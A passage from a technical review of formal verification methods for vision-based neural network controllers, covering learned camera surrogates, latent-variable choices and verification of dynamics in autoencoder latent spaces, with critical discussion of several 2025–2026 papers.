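A controller that makes fewer decisions a second is easier to verify because the car moves further between roundings. Cutting the rate from 10 decisions a second to 5 reduced the share of undecided cells from 7.4 per cent to 3.5 per cent, although the number of cells with collisions rose slightly. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* reports the same effect for the taxiing aircraft, where the share of cells proved safe fell from 90 per cent at one decision a second to 76 per cent at 10 and to zero at 100. This fall is an artefact of the method,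 since more frequent decisions usually improve control.

The same work avoids the problem by replacing the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error margin, which tools for continuous motion can handle. For a controller that acts continuously, this gives 84 per cent, but that figure is only partly proved because, in about 80 per cent of the cells, verifiers could not determine whether the error margin is valid.

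Another weakness of the braking proofs is that they cover a very narrow range of latents. The GAN generates its image from the distance and four latent variables. In training, the latent variables followed a standard Gaussian, but in verification each stays between −0.01 and 0.01, a range that contains only about four in a billion of the training latents. The surrogate therefore generates practically one image for any given distance, and the proofs cover hardly any variation in light or weather.

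### Latents that stand for physical conditions

Even with a wider box, nobody could say which conditions it represents. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore trains a surrogate whose latents are physical quantities. In its colour version of the braking system, z is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The set g(s, Z) then consists of the images seen from state s at every altitude of the sun.

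A linear layer turns the state into a coarse 4-by-4 grid of features, and three stages of transposed convolutions enlarge it to 32 by 32. The latent enters only near the end, through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). This operation changes each channel h of the image features to

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The model applies FiLM to the last feature map and again to the image, just before a final tanh. Both γ and β start at zero, so at the beginning of training the image depends on the state alone. FiLM treats a whole channel alike, which makes it good at changing brightness and colour and poor at moving an obstacle.

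The difficult part of verifying FiLM is bounding the product of two uncertain numbers, γ and h. Akinwande and colleagues use the McCormick relaxation, which places planes above and below the product. If γ lies between 0 and 0.4 and h between 0 and 1, the product at the midpoint of both ranges is 0.1, while the planes give bounds of 0 and 0.2. Halving either range halves this gap. The researchers avoid layer normalisation because it divides by a number that depends on the input, and verifiers bound such divisions loosely.

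The training images for the colour model come from 240 simulated drives, each with a fixed sun altitude. Whole drives are set aside for testing, which is stricter than SEVIN's random split of frames. The loss adds the absolute pixel error to 1 − SSIM, where SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. The loss doesn't include the controller, so several controllers can share one surrogate. Training takes about 30 seconds on one H100 graphics processor.

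Akinwande and colleagues compared the world models with the earlier GANs on recorded frames. The error is the root of the mean squared pixel error:

| System | Surrogate | Parameters | Error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2,760,000 | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| | Small GAN copy | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| | World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| | World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
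| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with attention | 3,860,000 | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The colour GAN has about 130 times as many parameters as the world model but reproduces the frames less well. The comparison favours the world model, though, because it received each frame's true sun altitude while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range. Nobody outside Cai's group knows which frames the braking GANs were trained on, so these GANs may have learned a somewhat different scene.

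The taxiing comparison is fairer because Akinwande and colleagues retrained the convolutional GAN on the same frames as their own models, and the small copy's training data even included the test frames. The world models still had lower errors, perhaps partly because their training rewards a close match to each frame, whereas a GAN's training rewards only plausible images. Only the colour model has a physical latent, so the other two tests measure decoder quality rather than any benefit of physical latents.

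### A five-part procedure

Akinwande and colleagues also changed the verification. They use the same 100 by 100 cells as Cai and colleagues, but follow the bounds from each starting cell through the run instead of rounding them to whole cells after every step. A cell passes through up to five analyses:

1. **Falsification** simulates 5,000 random starting states and latents from the cell. If one run hits the obstacle and a more precise calculation confirms it, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
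2. **Forward analysis** bounds the images, the action and the next state at every step. The cell is safe if the car's highest possible speed reaches zero before its shortest possible distance does.
3. **Adaptive refinement** cuts an undecided cell into up to 6 by 6 smaller ones, and in a few cases 12 by 12. It can also split neurons. Before this, the procedure adjusts the slopes of the linear relaxations to tighten the bounds.
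4. **Symbolic analysis** unrolls several steps and bounds them together, as Cai and colleagues do.
5. **Backward analysis** starts from the collision and computes which states could lead to it in the remaining time. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step contain none of these states, the cell is safe.

Backward analysis helps because forward bounds widen with every step, and a run can last 238 steps. The procedure can stop the forward calculation while the bounds are still fairly tight, then cover the rest of the run by working backward from its end.

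The grayscale test uses Cai and colleagues' GAN, so any improvement in that test comes from the procedure rather than a better surrogate. The colour test uses the world model.

| Cells decided by | Grayscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification (unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Slope adjustment and refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
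| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

On the grayscale system, the procedure decided all 10,000 cells. Of the 3,868 that the earlier method had left undecided, all but one were safe, so nearly all the uncertainty had come from loose bounds. Those 3,868 cells took almost all the computing time. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had proved took less than 10 GPU-hours.

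Akinwande and colleagues give 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method. That number may come from a different test, because Cai and colleagues report it in their appendix for a controller that acts 10 times a second, not 20. They also added up times from different machines. In any case, closed-loop proofs take far longer than SEVIN's sub-second checks of single decisions, averaging almost ten minutes for a safe cell.

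On the colour system, the procedure decided 82 per cent of the cells. It had not analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, so the result is weak evidence of how many it could eventually decide. On the grayscale system, the first 80 per cent of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20 per cent took 880. If the colour system follows the same pattern, finishing it will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

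The colour result also concerns an easier system than the one Cai and colleagues published. Akinwande and colleagues replaced both the GAN, which did not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU, and the network that estimates distance from the image. The original distance network uses attention, which lets every part of an image influence every other part and which verifiers bound poorly. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells with a convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the largest network was the most accurate, with an average distance error of 17 centimetres, against 38 for the other two. Choosing the network that is easiest to verify may therefore mean choosing a less accurate one.

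They describe the colour benchmark as previously unsolved, which is true at 20 decisions a second. But at 10 decisions a second, Cai and colleagues had already proved 5,707 cells with the original GAN and attention network, leaving 7.8 per cent undecided after about 3,600 hours of computing.

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The guarantees hold for the surrogate, no formal result connects it to a real camera, and all the frames come from simulators. They don't know why symbolic analysis decides so few cells. They don't claim that the bounds are safe against rounding errors, though they recheck the decisive signs in higher precision. Both systems have only two state variables, and with four, a grid with 100 divisions per variable would have 100 million cells.

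### The dispute over latents

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, argue that a surrogate should have no latents. A GAN uses latents to vary its images, but a verifier needs the exact image for each state. The latents also have no physical meaning, and so no natural limits. Choosing a wide latent box loosens the bounds at every step, while any narrower choice is arbitrary. Their surrogate therefore generates a single image for each state.

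To test this, they verified the control exercises with both kinds of surrogate, using a latent range of ±0.8 for the GAN. With the GAN, the verifier confirmed 76 per cent of the starting cells that really lead to the goal on both CartPole and Pendulum. Without latents, it confirmed 85 per cent on CartPole and 93 per cent on Pendulum. The MountainCar result is unclear. They write that the verifier confirmed no cells with the GAN, but their published scores, read in the same way as the others, would mean that it confirmed every cell, including those that fail.

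Geng's group measured narrower robustness intervals with a latent-free decoder, as described in the section on training, which supports their case. However, all these tests favor a surrogate without latents. In CartPole, the image depends only on the positions of the cart and pole, so one image per state is correct and a latent can only add error. On a road, one state can produce different images, because the same car at the same distance looks different at noon and at dusk.

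Akinwande and colleagues' main objection is that a surrogate drawing one image per state has no variation to check, so a proof based on it covers only one lighting condition, or perhaps an average of several that no camera records. They still use latent variables, but choose ones whose ranges a person can understand. A user who wants a guarantee only for a high sun can limit the sun's angle to between 40 and 90 degrees and run the verifier again.

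The real system still varies when the surrogate leaves out the latents, and that variation becomes part of the difference between the surrogate and the camera. Geng and colleagues bound this difference statistically. They start the real loop and the surrogate loop from the same states, record the largest difference between the two runs, and use conformal prediction to find a limit Δ that the difference in a new pair of runs should not exceed, with 95 per cent probability. Widening the final reachable set by Δ gives a guarantee for the loop with the real camera, which in these tests is the simulator's renderer.

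| System | Δ with the GAN | Δ without latents | Good cells confirmed, no widening | Good cells confirmed, widened by Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

Removing the latents made Δ much smaller, but on CartPole even this smaller Δ made most of the proofs fail, because slight errors grow quickly when a pole is balancing. Changing light would presumably make Δ larger. The same Δ applies to every starting state, including those where the light makes no difference to the controller.

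Neither group's experiments settle the dispute. Geng and colleagues don't test any system whose appearance can change while its state stays the same. Akinwande and colleagues compare their model only with GANs, and they don't measure how many proofs they lose by letting the sun move. They could measure this by verifying the colour system again with a fixed sun and counting the cells that are provable only then.

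For outdoor cameras, Akinwande and colleagues seem to have the better argument, because "safe at any height of the sun" is a claim someone can use. But physical latents require a person to know what varies and record it for each training image, which is easy for the sun in a simulator and hard for worn paint or dirt on a lens. Akinwande and colleagues have so far tried only one such latent. When the state determines the image, as with a fixed camera under constant indoor light, Geng and colleagues' approach is simpler and gives tighter bounds.

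### Is a VAE unsuitable for the loop?

Akinwande and colleagues also reject VAEs (citing SEVIN) and formal models of the perception process as surrogates. They write that these either miss some of the variation in the camera's images or are too hard to verify in closed loop. They don't say which problem applies to which method, and they test neither method.

SEVIN is meant to compare controllers on clean and altered images, one decision at a time, so criticizing it for not verifying the closed loop misses its purpose. Parameshwaran and Wang explicitly contrast this aim with the closed-loop work of Katz and Corso's group. Nobody has tried to verify SEVIN's decoder in a closed loop, so we don't know whether it would be too hard.

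The point about variation is also doubtful. SEVIN's autoencoders learn from frames with different brightness and blur, whereas the colour world model varies only the sun. But Parameshwaran and Wang don't report how accurately their decoders reproduce new frames, so they can't refute the criticism.

A stronger objection is that SEVIN's decoder doesn't take the vehicle's state as an input. If the reachable set contains all positions between 0.1 and 0.2 metres from the centre, the verifier can't determine which latent codes to check, or which codes come next after the car has moved. A conditional VAE whose decoder receives the state could solve this. Its code would only have to describe variation that the state doesn't determine, such as light or worn markings, and it would learn this variation without labels. But its latents would again have no physical units, and the user would have to justify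 the size of the latent box with measurements on new frames.

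## Verifying the dynamics inside the latent space

SEVIN and the learned cameras turn latent codes into images and verify the controller on those images. An autoencoder can also help verification without its decoder. The encoder compresses the complete state of a system into a few numbers, and the proof is about how this code changes from one step to the next.

Verifying the dynamics in the latent space is meant to reduce the number of cells to check. A grid with ten intervals per axis has 100 cells in two dimensions and 10²⁶ in 26 dimensions. At a billion cells per second, a computer would need about three billion years to check the larger grid.

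### One code, many next codes

An encoder that compresses a state discards information, so several states can share one code and then move to different codes. Reed, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2025), in *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction*, give a small example with two state variables:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + yₖ and yₖ₊₁ = 0.1xₖ − yₖ.

The encoder keeps only the sum, z = x + y. Adding the two equations gives a next code of 1.1x, but z alone does not determine x. The states (0.4, 0.1) and (0, 0.5) both have the code 0.5, but their next codes are 0.44 and 0. If x and y can each be anything from −1 to 1, then x ranges from −0.5 to 1 among states with code 0.5, so the next code can be anything from −0.55 to 1.1.

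Such a system has inclusion dynamics, meaning that each code leads to a set of possible next codes:

zₖ₊₁ ∈ G(zₖ), where G(z) = {E(f(x)) : E(x) = z}.

Here f is the law of motion with the controller included. An ordinary regression model would predict a single next code for z = 0.5, probably somewhere in the middle of the range, and a proof based on it would not cover the other possible next codes.

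### From recorded steps to a finite graph

Reed and colleagues verify a system whose law of motion they treat as unknown. They have only recorded pairs, each consisting of a state and the state one step later. The usual task is to reach a goal region without first entering an unsafe one. Their procedure is:

1. Train an encoder on the recorded pairs.
2. Find out where the goal and unsafe regions lie in the latent space.
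3. Fit a model of G that returns a set of next codes.
4. Divide the latent space into cells, and draw an arrow from each cell to every cell the system might enter next.
5. Find the cells from which every path of arrows reaches the goal safely. Split the undecided cells that have an arrow to a decided cell, and repeat.

The encoder makes each latent variable a convex function of the state, so the function's graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Non-negative weights after the first layer and convex, increasing activation functions ensure this. Further restrictions on the layers are meant to ensure that the states sharing a code form one connected set, so that G(z) is connected too. ReLU is unsuitable because it maps all negative inputs to zero, which can give states from separate regions the same code.

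Reed and colleagues also state that this encoder maps every convex set of states to a convex set of codes. That is false in general. Let s(v) = ln(1 + eᵛ), a smooth version of ReLU, and encode (x, y) as

(s(x) + 0.01s(y), s(−x) + 0.01s(y)).

This encoder obeys all their restrictions. With y = 0, the states x = −3 and x = 3 have the codes (0.06, 3.06) and (3.06, 0.06), whose midpoint is (1.56, 1.56). No state with y between −1 and 1 has this midpoint as its code, because the two numbers in a code are equal only if x = 0, and then both are about 0.70. The mistake seems to make the method less precise but not unsound, because the later steps mainly need regions that are large enough.

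During training, a helper network predicts a ball that should contain the next code. One loss term penalises next codes outside the ball, and another penalises the ball's radius, since a large enough ball would always contain the next code. The other three terms are a reconstruction loss, a variational autoencoder loss meant to stop the latent space from collapsing, and a term that keeps distances between codes similar to distances between states. After training, the encoder returns one fixed code per state, and the proof uses neither the decoder nor the helper network.

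Reed and colleagues trained the encoder twice with each of several combinations of these terms. One of the two runs without the variational term gave a usable latent space, but neither run without the distance term did. Leaving out the separate reconstruction term did not cause these failures, perhaps because the variational loss already rewards reconstruction. Two runs per setting are few, but they suggest that the variational term is not enough by itself.

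To locate an unsafe region, the method encodes N random states from it, takes the convex hull of their codes and enlarges the hull by a distance ε. Any cell that touches the enlarged hull counts as unsafe. A cell counts as a goal only if it lies inside the hull of the encoded goal states and outside the enlarged hulls of everything else, so a cell that mixes goal states with other states never counts as a goal.

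The distance ε must be large enough that the enlarged hull contains the whole region with probability at least 1 − δ. This is hard to achieve when states have many dimensions, because the codes of random states rarely fall near the edge of the region's image in the latent space. For example, if the region is a ball of radius 1 in 26 dimensions and the encoder keeps two of the coordinates, the codes fill a disc of radius 1, but the outermost of 10,000 random states typically lies only about 0.7 from the disc's centre. So ε would have to be nearly 0.3. An explicit formula in the paper gives about 0.001 for this case with δ = 0.01, which is far too small. Sampling only physically possible states, as was done in the experiments where feasible, reduces the problem because such states usually vary in far fewer directions.

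**The set-valued model.** Gaussian process regression uses recorded values of a function to predict its value at a new point, along with a standard deviation σ that grows with distance from the data. If the function is smooth enough that a certain norm of it is at most B, the prediction error is at most Bσ. But this method requires a function with one output per input, and G has many outputs for each input.

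Reed and colleagues therefore add a hidden coordinate c, which makes the next code an ordinary function of z and c. In the example above, c could be x itself, and the next code would be 1.1c. The data doesn't include c, so the method has to choose a value for each recorded pair during training. To predict G(z), it takes the next codes for every value of c in its range and adds the error bound.

The proof assumes that training has found an accurate c, which the method does not check. Also, with two latent variables, the predicted next codes trace a curve as c varies, whereas the true set may fill an area. One box around the entire curve could still cover that area, but the method splits the range of c to get tighter bounds, and the smaller boxes around the resulting pieces of the curve might miss part of the area.

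If every path from a cell meets the specification, then with confidence at least 1 − δ, the real system also meets it from every state whose code lies in that cell. Here δ is the risk that the sampled regions are too small, not the rate at which the system crashes. One badly sampled region could invalidate the proofs for many cells. The theorem also requires noise-free measurements of the full state, a known domain that contains every run, and valid values for B and for how fast the system and encoder can change.

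### Three systems reduced to two dimensions

The first test system has three state variables. Each step rotates two of them by an angle that depends on the third and multiplies all three by 0.7. The property to verify is that every variable ends up between −0.2 and 0.2 without leaving the range from −1 to 1. Learning the model and mapping the regions took less than four minutes, and building the graph took about ten minutes. The method proved the property for the entire latent space.

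This result checks that the method works on a system that can be verified without it. When Reed and colleagues assumed that the dynamics were known, verification in the original three dimensions also succeeded for every state. One can also prove the property by hand. The two rotating variables start at most √2 from the origin, and each step shrinks this distance by 30 per cent, so every run reaches the goal within six steps.

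The second system adds three state variables, all cosines and sines of existing quantities, for a total of six. In the original space, the method took 3,064 seconds and verified only the states already in the goal. In the two-dimensional latent space, it again verified every state. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the reduction helps, although the added variables carry no new information.

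Shared codes caused a problem when an obstacle was added. The method classed some cells as violating the specification, but only about 40 per cent of simulated runs from those cells hit the obstacle. The rest reached the goal. A cell without a proof may therefore contain many safe states, or only safe ones.

The largest system is a robot that moves in a plane. Its state has 26 numbers, of which 24 are range readings in evenly spaced directions. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers the robot from these readings and the direction to the goal. The results were:

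| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Training the encoder | 503 s |
| Training the Gaussian process | 63 s |
| Building and refining the graph | 6,239 s |
| Share of latent space verified | 48.15% |

Building the graph took more than 90 per cent of the time, even with only two latent variables. The 48 per cent is a share of area in the latent space, so the share of starting positions could be higher or lower.

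The theorem does not fully support this result either. It assumes that the state changes continuously, but a range reading jumps when its beam moves past the edge of an obstacle. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this and say they verify a set of continuous functions that captures the jumps. They find that the unverified areas border the places where the readings jump.

The comparison with 10²⁶ cells is also less impressive than it sounds, because with the obstacles and goal fixed, the robot's two position coordinates determine all its readings. The learned latent space looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. Someone with a map and a model of the sensor could have put a grid on the position directly. The method is more useful when nobody has such a model. Moving obstacles would be a harder test, because two numbers could no longer describe the situation.

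In another experiment, the same kind of robot had to visit two goals and avoid an obstacle forever. After five rounds of refinement, the method had verified most of the area where success is possible. The controller has no memory, so from some positions the robot reaches one goal and keeps circling there.

### From a latent proof back to the real system

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, start from a latent model that predicts one next code and ask how wrong it may be. They use it to design a new controller that reads only the code. Write f for the real system under this controller and f_z for the latent model. The model error γ is an upper limit on

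‖E(f(x)) − f_z(E(x))‖

over all relevant states x. It compares two ways of getting the next code: letting the real system move and then encoding, or encoding first and then using the latent model. A second version of the condition makes the comparison in the original state space, and either version is enough for the theorems.

To prove stability, one finds a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target code and positive elsewhere. At every step of the latent model, V must shrink at least by a factor ρ below 1. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between codes, the model error can add at most Lγ per step on the real system:

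V(E(f(x))) ≤ ρV(E(x)) + Lγ.

Repeating this step shows that V eventually stays close to or below Lγ/(1 − ρ). If the latent model were perfect, the code would converge to the target, but the real state could still be far from its own target. For example, the encoder z = x + y maps the state (100, −100) to the code 0.

Safety works similarly. A barrier function b is non-negative on the codes to be certified, and each latent step may use up at most a share α of it, so b(f_z(z)) ≥ (1 − α)b(z). On the real system, b can then fall to −Lγ/α but no further, because at that value the next step gives at least

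(1 − α)(−Lγ/α) − Lγ = −Lγ/α.

The system is safe if every code with b at or above this limit is safe. A code counts as safe only if no unsafe state shares it.

Lutkus and colleagues tested the stability result on CartPole, compressing its four state variables to two. They estimated L = 25.60, γ = 0.0183 and ρ = 0.85. With these estimates, the theorem implies that if V starts at or below 6.71, it stays in that range and settles towards 3.13 or less. Measuring the effect of the model error directly, instead of using the general bound Lγ, lowered the limit from 3.13 to 1.93. Simulated runs reached the target itself, and from a larger set of starting states than the theorem covers. But the constants come from grids and sampled runs, and the researchers state that the experiment does not rigorously verify stability.

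Their safety example does have a proof. One vehicle must stay at least 4.5 units from another that drives at constant velocity. They chose the encoder by hand instead of training it, and it reduces six state variables to three: the relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. An unknown disturbance of size up to 1 causes the model error, so γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the barrier can fall to −0.5, so a controller designed for a distance of 5 keeps the vehicles at least 4.5 apart. All states with the same code have the same distance between the vehicles, so the encoder discards nothing that matters for safety.

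### Two ways to pay for lost information

In the small example with z = x + y, the next code can lie anywhere from −1.1 to 1.1 when z = 0, so even the best single prediction can be wrong by 1.1. Lutkus and colleagues would therefore have to use a γ of at least 1.1 for every code. Reed and colleagues let the set vary with the code, and it shrinks to a point at z = 2, where only the state (1, 1) is possible.

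| | Reed and colleagues | Lutkus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they verify | An existing controller, from recorded steps | A new controller that reads only the code |
| Encoder | Convex, with restricted layers | Any smooth or suitably invertible encoder |
| Shared codes | A set of next codes | One error limit, and no certified code that an unsafe state shares |
| Required constants | Smoothness limits for the system and encoder | γ and L over all relevant states |
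| Left unproved | That the hidden coordinate is accurate, and that the theorem fits the robot's jumping readings | The constants for the learned pole-balancing model, and that the full state reaches the target |

The set-based approach seems better for checking an existing controller because it can describe uncertainty where it occurs. The theorems of Lutkus and colleagues are simpler to audit but useful only if γ is small.

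In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a harder system, a drone with a hanging load, and compressed its 16 state variables to eight. They also treated the measured state as uncertain and checked the barriers for every state the drone might be in. The drone passed through a gate without a collision in all five runs, compared with one of five when they checked only the measured state. But the model error reached 2.46, far too large for the margins in their barriers, so the theorem gave no guarantee for the real drone.

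### When the latent model is exact

A small γ does not guarantee safety either. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system whose encoder keeps one state variable and discards another. The discarded variable grows without limit and makes the system less and less safe, but it never affects the variable that the encoder keeps. The latent model is therefore exact (γ = 0), and a barrier function on the code always indicates that the system is safe. No monitor can detect the danger from the codes and control inputs alone.

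The example is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, which does not apply here. Each code in the example also represents an unsafe state, so no code counts as safe. The example shows that their condition on shared codes is as important as the model error and, with a learned encoder, may be much harder to check.

Mootz and colleagues measure the problem by the fiber defect, which is how far the true safety value can drop between states with the same code. They trained 60 encoders for CartPole, half of them with an extra loss that keeps the cart's position readable from the code. The encoders with the extra loss had a slightly worse average γ (1.29 against 0.96) but a much lower median fiber defect (0.032 against 0.803). The estimated safety bound was useful for 29 of these 30 encoders and for none of the others. These figures are estimated from samples, so they help to choose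 an encoder but do not certify it.

The training loss can also determine whether a latent controller works. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, simulated a flexible arm with 40 state variables that has to balance upright. When training rewarded only accurate prediction of future codes, the encoder dropped the one unstable bending motion because this made the codes easier to predict, and the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. When the predicted codes also had to reconstruct the full state over many steps, the resulting controller brought the arm upright. Lutkus and colleagues also prove that, for linear systems, a sufficiently long reconstruction horizon makes a stabilising controller possible if the code has enough dimensions. Training only to predict codes does not guarantee this for any horizon length.

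For controllers that read camera images, the encoder would have to work from the image, because the full state is not available. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies filters that use such codes to block dangerous actions. If a safe and an unsafe situation share a code, the filter must block the same action in both or allow it in both. In a navigation task with images of 64 by 64 pixels, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels gave safe and unsafe situations the same code least often, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions. Even that encoder cannot recover information missing from the image, such as an obstacle's speed when the input is a single frame.
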